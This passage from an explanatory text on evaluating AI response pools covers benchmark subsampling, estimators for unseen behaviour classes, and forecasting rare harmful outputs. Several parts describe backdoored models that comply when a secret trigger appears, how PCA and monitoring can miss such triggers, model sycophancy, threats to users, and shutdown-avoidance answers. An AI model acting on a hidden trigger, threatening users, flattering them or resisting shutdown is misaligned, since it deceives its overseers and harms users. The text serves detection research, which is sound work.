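Here b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, or how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. TinyBenchmarks clusters the questions by these parameters and selects the question nearest to each centre. It can also use the fitted model to predict results on the questions it skipped.

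### Clustering in a production study

*Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) tested both kinds of clustering on an agent that answers questions about data for tens of thousands of monthly users. Each run of the agent's 519-question benchmark takes about three hours. The paper used the earlier half of 574 past runs to choose questions and the later half to test those choices.

One clustering method grouped questions by which past runs had passed them, and another by item-response parameters, as in tinyBenchmarks. A third sorted the questions by difficulty, cut the list into equal parts and took the question nearest the median of each part. The table shows the average error in the estimated pass rate, in percentage points. The last three columns use only the weighted results of the chosen questions.

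| Questions run | Random | Clusters by past results | Clusters by item-response parameters | Difficulty strata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.48 | 6.24 | 10.44 | 8.10 |
| 50 | 4.41 | 3.44 | 7.95 | 3.37 |
| 100 | 2.94 | 2.93 | 4.21 | 2.71 |
| 200 | 1.79 | 2.51 | 2.47 | 1.43 |
| 300 | 1.18 | 1.38 | 1.63 | 1.06 |
| 400 | 0.69 | 1.07 | 0.94 | 0.51 |

Clustering by past results did much better than random selection with 10 questions, tied with it at 100 and fell behind at 200. Between 100 and 200 questions, the error from random selection fell by 39%, while the error from clustering fell by only 14%. A bias in the representatives that shrinks slowly as the groups get smaller would produce this pattern. Adding predictions from the item-response model helped both clustering methods, but they still did worse than random selection with 200 or more questions.

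She and Lin built each set of chosen questions only once, whereas the random figures average 20 draws. Some of the differences between neighbouring budgets may therefore be luck. But the clustering methods trailed at every budget from 200 to 400, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole result.

She and Lin suggest two reasons why their results conflict with those of tinyBenchmarks, which found selecting questions by item-response parameters consistently effective. Their past runs all came from versions of one agent and may have contained too few distinct patterns to estimate several parameters per question. They also ran a much larger fraction of the benchmark. A hundred questions made up 19% of theirs, but less than 1% of the roughly 14,000 in MMLU, a general knowledge test used for tinyBenchmarks. Random sampling becomes more accurate as it covers more of the pool, which leaves less room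 for other selection methods to improve on it.

The difficulty strata did better than random selection at every budget, even though they also use a fixed central question from each group. Within a narrow band of difficulty, an agent has a similar chance of passing each question, and the questions slightly harder than the median roughly balance those slightly easier. The term r_k − m_k therefore tends to be small, or to cancel across groups. The advantage also held for 299 runs of five other agent families. With 200 questions, the average error was 1.49 points, compared with 1.86 for random selection.

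The most accurate method was adaptive: it chose each question based on the earlier results. With 200 questions, its error was 1.03 points. The team still deployed the difficulty strata, because a fixed set is simpler to run and lets developers compare results on the same questions across versions. She and Lin recommend running the whole benchmark periodically to check that the estimates haven't drifted.

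For a response pool, the nearest equivalent to difficulty is a judge's estimate of how likely each response is to be harmful. An evaluator can sort the responses by this estimate, cut the list into bands and draw at random from each. Random draws keep the evaluator's estimate for the whole pool unbiased even if the judge orders the responses poorly.

### Why random selection is hard to beat

Lin and colleagues give the formula behind the strength of random selection. The average of B questions drawn at random from N has an expected error of zero and a variance of

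(1 − B/N) v / B

where v is the variance of the model's scores across all N questions. If a model passes half of 1,000 questions, a random 100 give its pass rate with a standard error of 4.7 points. The evaluator needs no earlier results and doesn't have to decide what makes two questions alike.

Zero expected error doesn't guarantee that a particular draw is good. A benchmark designer usually draws one set of questions and reuses it for every model, so an unlucky draw affects all of them. Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, analyse this risk. Models tend to fail the same questions, so if a draw contains too many easy ones, nearly every model's score will be too high. The standard deviation of this shared error is

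s = c σ √[ρ + (1 − ρ)/M]

Here M is the number of models, σ is the standard deviation of a model's scores across questions, and ρ is the average correlation between two models' scores. The factor c depends on how many questions are drawn and how many are in the pool. Testing more models shrinks only the second term under the root. If ρ is 0.25, the shared error cannot fall below half its value for a single model. Most draws of questions produce small errors, but a few produce large errors for nearly every model.

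Their method, BestRand, tries to avoid the bad draws:

1. Draw a random set of questions four times as large as the number needed, and run five "probe" models on it.
2. Draw 128 random candidate subsets of the required size from this set.
3. Keep the candidate on which the probe models' average scores are closest to their averages on the larger set.
4. Run all the other models on that subset only.

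Ling and colleagues compared methods on 70 benchmarks. The table shows the average error in percentage points on the 44 text benchmarks for each fraction of questions kept. ZipBench is another method that clusters questions and weights the representatives.

| Method | 2% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor Points | 7.68 | 6.78 | 6.41 | 4.72 |
| TinyBenchmarks | 7.45 | 3.26 | 2.26 | 1.45 |
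| ZipBench | 6.48 | 3.03 | 2.02 | 1.10 |
| Random | 7.37 | 3.17 | 2.11 | 1.05 |
| BestRand | 6.27 | 2.67 | 1.73 | 0.85 |

Anchor Points was still off by 4.72 points after scoring half the questions, while random selection was off by about 1. Clustering can beat random selection, as ZipBench did by a small margin at every budget in the table except 50%. On the 16 benchmarks that included images or other media, ZipBench was the best method at the 2% budget.

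These tests put selection methods that rely on past results at a disadvantage by giving them only five earlier models to learn from. Those methods improved when Ling and colleagues provided more models, and with hundreds or thousands, BestRand was only comparable to the best of them. The comparison is therefore most relevant to evaluators with few past results, which is usually the case for a new pool of responses.

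An evaluator can adapt BestRand to a response pool by using a cheap judge instead of the probe models. The judge labels the whole pool, and the evaluator then draws many random samples of 100 and keeps one in which the judge flagged the same share of responses as in the whole pool. People then score only that sample. With the judge from the earlier example, an exact match would reduce the standard error from 2.5 to about 2.0 points.

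### Representatives for several scores at once

Evaluators often score the same responses for more than one quality, such as harmfulness, accuracy and tone. A set of representatives that works for one score may fail for the others. Lin and colleagues tested this on 15 benchmark configurations with 85 scores in total. They chose 20% of the questions using one score and used those questions to estimate the other scores. The estimates were worse than those from random selection in 70.5% to 97.7% of comparisons, depending on the method.

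This failure did not occur on DeepResearch Bench, where all the scores rank models almost identically. Questions chosen for one score worked about as well for the others as random questions did. But harmfulness and tone, for example, could easily vary independently across responses. Representatives chosen for one might then misrepresent the other, while a random sample represents both.

HoloCosm looks for questions that work for all the scores together. It starts from the best of 128 random subsets and repeatedly swaps questions in and out, accepting a swap only if it reduces the average error across all scores without distorting the ranking of models too much. It then corrects each new model's average:

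corrected average = average on chosen questions + (Z − Z_S)

Z is the average score of six earlier models on the whole benchmark, and Z_S is their average on the chosen questions. If the earlier models scored 3 points higher on the chosen questions than on the whole benchmark, the method subtracts 3 points from the new model's score.

The table shows the average error across the 15 configurations with 20% of the questions. Each error is divided by the standard deviation of the models' true scores, so 0.24 means about a quarter of the typical spread between models.

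| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Anchor Points, best choice of single score | 0.55 |
| Random | 0.37 |
| K-means on all scores, weighted by cluster size | 0.32 |
| Random with the correction | 0.28 |
| HoloCosm | 0.24 |

K-means beat random selection here, so clustering can help when it uses all the scores that the evaluator cares about. But random selection with the correction did better than k-means. The correction accounts for about two thirds of HoloCosm's advantage over plain random selection, and the search for good questions accounts for the rest. On three benchmarks with only one score each, HoloCosm and random selection had similar average errors of 1.3 and 1.5 points.

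The same correction works with a judge in place of the earlier models. If people find 8 harmful responses in a random 100, and the judge flags 13% of that sample but 10% of the pool, the corrected rate is 8 + 10 − 13 = 5%. But a judge with many false flags also adds noise. With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, the full correction only reduces the standard error from 2.5 to 2.4 points, so it is better to use the judge's labels as strata.

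### Ranking models and estimating rates

Carefully chosen items have a clearer advantage when the aim is to rank models, because the ranking is still correct if every model's estimate is 5 points too high. For example, She and Lin reused old results for questions whose outcomes rarely changed. When they ran 39% of the questions and reused results for the rest, the average error was 4.62 points, compared with 1.79 for a random selection of about the same size. But reusing old results ranked the runs slightly better, with a rank correlation of 0.963 against 0.957.

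Zouhar, Cui and Sachan (2025), in *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?*, found the same contrast when choosing which texts people should rate to compare machine translation systems. Their best method selected texts on which an automatic metric ranked the systems in nearly the same order as it did on the whole collection. On data from a 2023 translation competition, this method needed 71% as many human ratings as random selection to rank the systems equally well.

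Their measure of ranking quality compares how confidently the sample and the whole collection place each system above another, with 100% for perfect agreement. Random selection scored 91.6% and the best method 93.4%. They also tried k-means on embeddings, which is closest to the usual way of clustering responses:

| What k-means clustered | Each chosen text counts equally | Weighted by cluster size |
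|---|---|---|
| Source texts | 92.3% | 91.5% |
| Translations | 91.8% | 89.3% |

Without weights, clustering was slightly better than random selection. Adding weights made it worse, probably because a few texts from large clusters then dominated the result. But an evaluator who wants a rate still needs the weights, as the 33.3% in the three-class example shows.

The chosen texts gave much worse estimates of the systems' average scores than randomly selected texts did. The average error was 0.008 for random selection and between 0.028 and 0.055 for the five main selection methods. Zouhar and colleagues explain that selecting texts for a property such as difficulty biases the average. Choosing the hardest texts, for example, makes every system look worse than it is. Difficult texts also tended to take people longer to rate, so a smaller sample may save less time than its size suggests.

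*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) applied similar selection to six safety benchmarks. On every benchmark where a rank correlation above 0.90 with the full benchmark was attainable, choosing questions adaptively for each model achieved it with at least 80% fewer questions. Fixed subsets gave similar savings. But the method picks questions that separate safer models from less safe ones, and for the fixed subsets it first discards questions on which the models hardly differ.

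A subset containing only the questions where models differ can't show directly how often a model behaves unsafely. Suppose every model handles the same 800 of 1,000 questions safely, and one model fails 40 of the other 200. Its unsafe rate is 4% on the whole benchmark but 20% on the subset. To recover the 4%, the evaluator has to include the discarded questions as a class, weighted by their share of the benchmark: 0.8 × 0% + 0.2 × 20% = 4%. This works for a new model only if it also handles those 800 questions safely, so the evaluator should still test each new model on a random sample of them.

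## Behaviour that never appears among the classes

A random sample can show how often a known behaviour occurs in a pool of responses, but it cannot show behaviours that are missing from the pool. A behaviour can be missing from the classes because the evaluator collected too few responses for it to appear, because the clustering put it in a larger class or discarded it as noise, or because the chosen prompts, models and settings could not produce it. Collecting more responses with the same prompts, models and settings helps only when the sample was too small.

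### How many responses it takes to see a rare behaviour

If a behaviour has probability p in every response, the chance that n independent responses contain no case of it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a behaviour has a probability of 0.1%, a sample of 1,000 responses has a 37% chance of containing no case of it. The evaluator needs about 3,000 responses for a 95% chance of at least one case, and about 9,200 for a 95% chance of at least five, which is still a tiny class. When n responses contain no case, the 95% upper limit on the behaviour's probability is about 3/n. So if none of 1,000 responses is harmful, the rate of harmful responses could still plausibly be as high as 0.3%.

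Repeated responses to one prompt often aren't independent samples of a model's overall behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves every time on one prompt in 1,000 and never on the others. Its overall rate is 0.1%, but an evaluator who collects ten responses to each of 100 random prompts has a 90% chance of missing the behaviour, because only 100 prompts were drawn. With one response to each of 1,000 prompts, the chance of missing it falls to 37%. The two designs would do equally well if the model were equally likely to misbehave on every prompt, so a new prompt is never worse than another response to an old one for finding rare behaviour.

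### Estimating what the sample missed

The calculation above requires a guess at p. Two older estimates, which ecologists use to count species, need only the sizes of the classes. Suppose 500 responses fall into 12 classes, of which 4 contain one response each and 2 contain two each.

The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953, gives the probability that the next response belongs to a class nobody has seen:

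unseen probability ≈ f₁/n

Here f₁ is the number of classes seen once, so the estimate is 4/500, or 0.8%. This works because if we remove one of the 500 responses at random, there is a 4 in 500 chance that the other 499 don't contain its class. The estimate is rough, with a standard error of about √(f₁ + 2f₂)/n, or 0.6 percentage points, where f₂ is the number of classes seen twice.

Chao1, named after the statistician Anne Chao, estimates the total number of classes from the number seen, k:

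total classes ≈ k + f₁²/(2f₂)

This gives 12 + 16/4 = 16, so about four classes are missing. Together, the two estimates suggest that each missing class has a probability of about 0.2%. A class that rare has a 37% chance of being absent from 500 responses, so the figures are at least consistent.

Chao1 is exact on average only if the rare classes, seen and unseen, are equally common. Otherwise it tends to underestimate the number of classes. *Nonparametric Inference on Unlabeled Histograms* (Ma and Yang, 2025) describes a butterfly collection from the Malay Peninsula with 118 species caught once, 74 caught twice and 304 never caught. The Chao1 estimate of the missing species is 94, less than a third of the true figure. Some of the 304 may have lived where nobody collected, and no calculation based on the catch could account for those.

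Both estimates depend heavily on classes with one member, and clustering mistakes are most likely in those classes. The table shows how a few clustering errors in the pool of 500 would affect the estimates.

| Grouping | Classes seen | Seen once | Seen twice | Unseen probability | Chao1 total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 12 | 4 | 2 | 0.8% | 16 |
| Three oddly worded refusals each get their own class | 15 | 7 | 2 | 1.4% | 27 |
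| Two classes seen once disappear into larger ones | 10 | 2 | 2 | 0.4% | 11 |

Three wrong splits among 500 responses raise the estimated number of missing classes from 4 to 12. Someone should therefore read every response that is alone in its class before using either formula. This example has only seven such responses.

The formulas also don't suit every algorithm. HDBSCAN doesn't produce clusters of one, so f₁ and the estimated unseen probability are always zero. Counting each noise point as its own class is no better, because a pool with 30% noise would then have an estimated unseen probability of at least 30%. The formulas are better suited to classes formed by comparing meanings, or by a judge that can add new labels.

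### Semantic alphabets and unlabelled histograms

McCabe and colleagues applied this kind of estimate to the number of distinct meanings a language model could give in answer to a prompt, which they call the semantic alphabet size. Studies of semantic entropy often use only ten responses per prompt. If the second most common meaning is half as common as the first, the third is a third as common as the first, and so on, ten responses miss an average of at least one meaning when there are more than four.

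Their starting point is the Good–Turing formula, rearranged as

alphabet size ≈ kn/(n − f₁)

If ten answers split 7, 1, 1 and 1 among four meanings, the formula gives an estimate of 4 × 10/7, or about 5.7 meanings. It assumes that the classes seen make up the same share of all classes as they do of the total probability, which is reasonable only when classes are about equally common. For the pool of 500 responses, the formula gives 12.1 classes, while Chao1 gives 16.

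The formula is also undefined when all the answers differ. McCabe and colleagues therefore add a second estimate. They link the answers in a network according to how strongly each implies the others, then measure how many loosely connected parts the network has. They use the larger estimate, or only the second when every answer differs, to correct semantic entropy for meanings missing from the sample.

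They tested the correction on five open models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters and four sets of questions, comparing estimates from ten answers with the entropy of 100 answers. The corrected estimate had the smallest average squared error in all 20 combinations of model and question set. On POTATO with the Phi-3.5 model, the error fell from 1.91 to 0.73. This is good evidence that the correction improves entropy estimates, but not that the estimated number of meanings is right, because nobody knows the true number. They also assumed the answers were grouped correctly, and warn that wrongly splitting answers into separate groups could make the final estimate too high.

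Ma and Yang use all the class sizes instead of only the smallest. They keep an unlabelled histogram of how many classes have each size, then search for the set of underlying probabilities that makes those sizes most likely. They can use these probabilities to estimate the entropy, the number of classes, or how many new classes a larger sample would contain.

The last of these would help an evaluator decide whether to collect more responses. A formula from Good and Toulmin (1956) predicts f₁t − f₂t² + f₃t³ − … new classes when the sample grows by a fraction t. If the six large classes in the pool of 500 have at least ten responses each, another 250 responses should reveal about 4 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.25 = 1.5 new classes. The formula becomes unstable when t is above 1. Ma and Yang tested their method on words from 60 of Shakespeare's sonnets. It predicted the number of new words in further samples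 better than the alternatives, particularly when t was at least 1, but they had to supply an outside estimate of his total vocabulary. A second version of the method estimates the total, and in simulations with 500 classes its estimate approached 500 as the sample grew.

They tested the method on language models only for detecting made-up answers through entropy, and they call the improvement moderate. For a small Llama model, AUROC rose from 0.654 to 0.662 on one set of questions and from 0.866 to 0.871 on another. For a Mistral model, it fell from 0.730 to 0.724 on a third set. The method has not yet been tested for counting the behaviours missing from a response pool.

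### When the clustering hides a rare behaviour

A behaviour can occur dozens of times in the pool and still have no class. Suppose an evaluator runs HDBSCAN on 10,000 responses and requires each cluster to contain at least 1% of them, which is 100 responses. A behaviour found in 60 responses can't form its own cluster, however distinctive it is. Collecting more responses won't help, because the minimum grows with the pool. With a fixed minimum of 20, the same behaviour could form a cluster once the pool passed about 3,300 responses.

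A low minimum cluster size can produce far more clusters than anyone wants to report. One solution is to use a high minimum for the main classes, then cluster the noise points and the largest classes again with a lower one.

Some evaluators move noise points into the nearest cluster so that every response has a class. This makes the class shares add up to 1, but it can make rare behaviour much harder to find. Suppose 60 responses show a rare behaviour, and all of them are among 2,000 noise points. They make up 3% of the noise, so a reader of 100 random noise points has a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If the evaluator moves them into a class that then has 6,000 responses, they make up 1% of it, and the chance of seeing one in a random 100 falls to 63%. A reader who sees only the medoid will never find them. Evaluators who reassign noise points should keep a record of the responses they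 moved.

Dimensionality reduction can lose a rare behaviour before the clustering starts. Small classes add little to the variance, so PCA easily drops what sets them apart. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, demonstrate this with a backdoored model, which refuses harmful requests unless the prompt contains a secret trigger. They ran PCA on the model's activations for 313 harmful prompts, 313 similar harmless ones, and a varying number of harmful prompts with the trigger. The first two components separated the triggered prompts from the rest when there were 313 of them, but not when there were only 10.

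Zhong and Raghunathan also cite results from AxBench, a test of methods for detecting concepts in activations. PCA's F1 score, which combines the share of real cases found with the share of flags that are correct, fell from 0.695 to 0.038 when the concept's share of the examples dropped from 50% to 1%. Part of this fall would happen with any detector. A detector that correctly classifies 90% of cases and 90% of non-cases has an F1 score of 0.90 on balanced data but only 0.15 when 1% of examples are cases, because false flags then outnumber correct ones.

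### Prompts, models and settings that rule a behaviour out

If no prompt in the pool contains the backdoor's trigger, the behaviour can't appear in any class. The Good–Turing estimate doesn't account for it either, since it covers only further responses collected in the same way. Sampling only at temperature zero has a similar effect, because it almost never produces a response that the model gives 1% of the time at ordinary settings.

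Prompts written by a language model can leave out a lot of what real users do. Kirk and colleagues had 530 people talk with four versions of Llama, then had GPT-4o simulate each person in the same experiment. When they clustered the users' messages, most of those in clusters on familiar policy debates, such as remote work and universal basic income, came from simulated users. Clusters on abortion, immigration to the UK, and Israel and Palestine contained only messages from real people. An evaluator who relied on the simulated users would have collected few responses on those subjects.

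The models were also more opinionated with simulated users than with people, by 1.25 points on a scale of 1 to 10, and more sycophantic (flattering or too ready to agree), by 0.41 points on the same scale. In conversations with people, sycophancy on either side tended to increase the other side's sycophancy in the next turn. But with simulated users, a more sycophantic user message tended to make the model's next response less sycophantic. A pool of simulated conversations could therefore contain plenty of sycophancy and still lack the pattern in which user and model make each other more sycophantic.

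A class's share of the pool also depends on the mix of models. Suppose an evaluator pools 1,000 responses from each of ten models, and 800 of the 10,000 fall into a class of unusually long warnings. If 780 of those come from one model, that model gives such warnings 78% of the time and the others about 0.2% of the time, but the pooled share of 8% makes them look fairly common among language models. The lists of metaphors for time, which came from only five of 15 models, are a milder case. Reporting each class's share for each model avoids this mistake.

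Pooling can also hide a behaviour. If one of the ten models threatens users in 5% of its responses, the threats make up 0.5% of the pool, too few for a cluster with a 1% minimum. If that model's responses were clustered separately, its 50 threats could form a cluster.

A rare behaviour can do more harm overall than a common one. In a service that produces a million responses a day, a behaviour with a probability of 0.01% will occur about 100 times a day. If each case does 10,000 times as much harm as an unnecessary refusal, and 5% of responses are unnecessary refusals, the rare behaviour does 20 times as much harm overall. The severity figures are judgements, but the evaluator has to make them, because ranking by class share alone would put the refusals first.

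### Forecasting a behaviour nobody has seen yet

If an evaluator can name a behaviour in advance, a small test can give some warning of what will happen at a much larger scale. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) base their forecasts on each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a response to it shows the behaviour. A prompt the model has refused every time so far may still have a probability of one in 10,000, and the prompts with the highest probabilities usually account for much of the risk.

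Their main method, called the Gumbel-tail method after a distribution from the statistics of extreme values, works as follows:

1. Draw a sample of prompts from the same distribution as those the model will receive in use.
2. Estimate each prompt's elicitation probability p, and convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, find S, the share of prompts that score higher.
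4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, to those ten points.
5. To forecast the worst of n prompts, find the score at which the line gives S = 1/n, and convert it back to a probability.

In effect, the method assumes that −log p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a one-in-a-million probability of producing a harmful response, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000. In base 10, −log p has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps falling at that rate, it will be 2.67 for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 1.78 for the worst of 100,000. The last figure corresponds to a probability of about 1.7%, even though sampling one response to each of the original 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have produced nothing harmful.

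Even low probabilities add up. The chance that at least one of n responses shows the behaviour, with one response per prompt, is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If 100,000 prompts each have a probability of one in 100,000, this chance is 63%, although no single prompt is dangerous by itself.

Jones and colleagues first tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. To avoid sampling millions of responses, they usually computed the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of a key word in it, directly from the model being tested. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 prompts and checked them against results on much larger sets, of up to 90,000 prompts for the worst-prompt forecasts. They compared the method, which fits a line to the ten highest scores, with one that fits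 a bell curve to all the scores.

The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| What they forecast | Gumbel-tail | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the worst prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a chosen probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, forecast from 1,000 prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

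The Gumbel-tail method is clearly better, but its average error of 1.7 means it was wrong by a factor of about 50. For the worst prompt, 72% of its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. In larger tests, which used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000, the share within a factor of ten rose to 86%. The method forecast too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve, which matters because a low forecast gives false reassurance.

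A smaller experiment, closer to an ordinary response pool, sampled 100 responses, and sometimes 500, from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 prompts and counted those that contained a key word. Forecasts for the worst prompt had an average error of 0.17 powers of ten, and they correctly predicted 75% of the time when the highest probability would exceed 0.5. The probabilities were much higher here, which makes large errors of this kind less likely. Repeated sampling also can't measure very small probabilities, since the lowest value above zero with 100 responses is 1%. An evaluator without access to the model's own probabilities would therefore need many responses to use the method for very rare behaviour.

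The method also worked on harmless-looking uses. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 system prompts, which are instructions that set up a model as, for example, a medical or sales assistant. They then tested how the same model, given these prompts, answered multiple-choice questions about gaining power or avoiding shutdown. The method's average error for the worst system prompt was 0.05 on the probability scale, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. However, a model's choice between two written options may not match what it would do in an open-ended task.

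The most important assumption is that the test prompts and the later prompts come from the same distribution. Users who adapt their attacks after each refusal break this assumption. The forecast is also based on ten prompts, so a different random sample could give a very different line. The larger sets were at most 1,000 times the size of the tests, whereas a popular model receives billions of prompts. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue to that scale but couldn't check this.

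### Reading the extremes

The forecasting method can't estimate the probability of a behaviour that nobody has thought of, because someone has to define the behaviour first. To find such behaviour, evaluators have to read unusual responses, and it is hard to decide in what way those responses should be unusual.

Zhong and Raghunathan take the answer from the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They compare a fine-tuned model, meaning one that has had further training, with the model it started from:

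1. Subtract the old weights from the new ones in selected parts of every layer.
2. Find the main directions of the difference with singular value decomposition, a relative of PCA. They keep the top 20 for each part.
3. Run the fine-tuned model on a large set of conversations, and measure how closely its activations align with each direction.
4. Read the conversations with the highest and lowest values for each direction.

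These conversations show where the extra training has the strongest effect, unlike a cluster's medoid, which shows what is usual in the data. The researchers applied the method to three open models, OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, with a million conversations. For each direction, GPT-5.1 summarised the ten highest and ten lowest conversations in at most ten words.

For Qwen, 26 of the summaries mentioned emoji, compared with one for OLMo and two for Llama. A separate test on 50 prompts where emoji would be appropriate supported this finding. Qwen used them in 50% of its responses, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. All three models also had directions for writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. Such material made up only 0.10% to 0.13% of the OLMo training examples checked, so someone reading typical examples would be unlikely to see it.

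The method can find only behaviour that occurs in the conversations it is given. Zhong and Raghunathan say that it can't reveal a backdoor if none of the conversations contains the trigger. It can also miss things that are present. Political content made up 1.7% to 3.7% of OLMo's training examples but didn't appear in any of the method's summaries, perhaps because training on it hardly changed the model's behaviour. And because each summary tends to keep only what its ten conversations have in common, it could leave out a single alarming one. Someone should read the extreme conversations, at least for directions where the summary is vague.

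The researchers also used the directions to monitor a model in use, by flagging any conversation that fell outside the range seen so far. This caught at least 93% of the responses to triggered prompts for eight of nine combinations of training method and trigger, and 67% for the ninth. The researchers think the ninth was lower because its trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the ordinary conversations, so the backdoor's activity already looked normal. Unlike an audit, which needs the earlier conversations to contain the behaviour, monitoring therefore works best when they don't.

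Most evaluators have neither set of weights, but they can still sort the pool by length, by a judge's harm score or by distance from the nearest centroid, and read ten responses from each end. Each ordering brings up different unusual responses, so several short lists are more useful than one long one. At least one ordering should not depend on the embeddings, in case the embeddings hide the behaviour.
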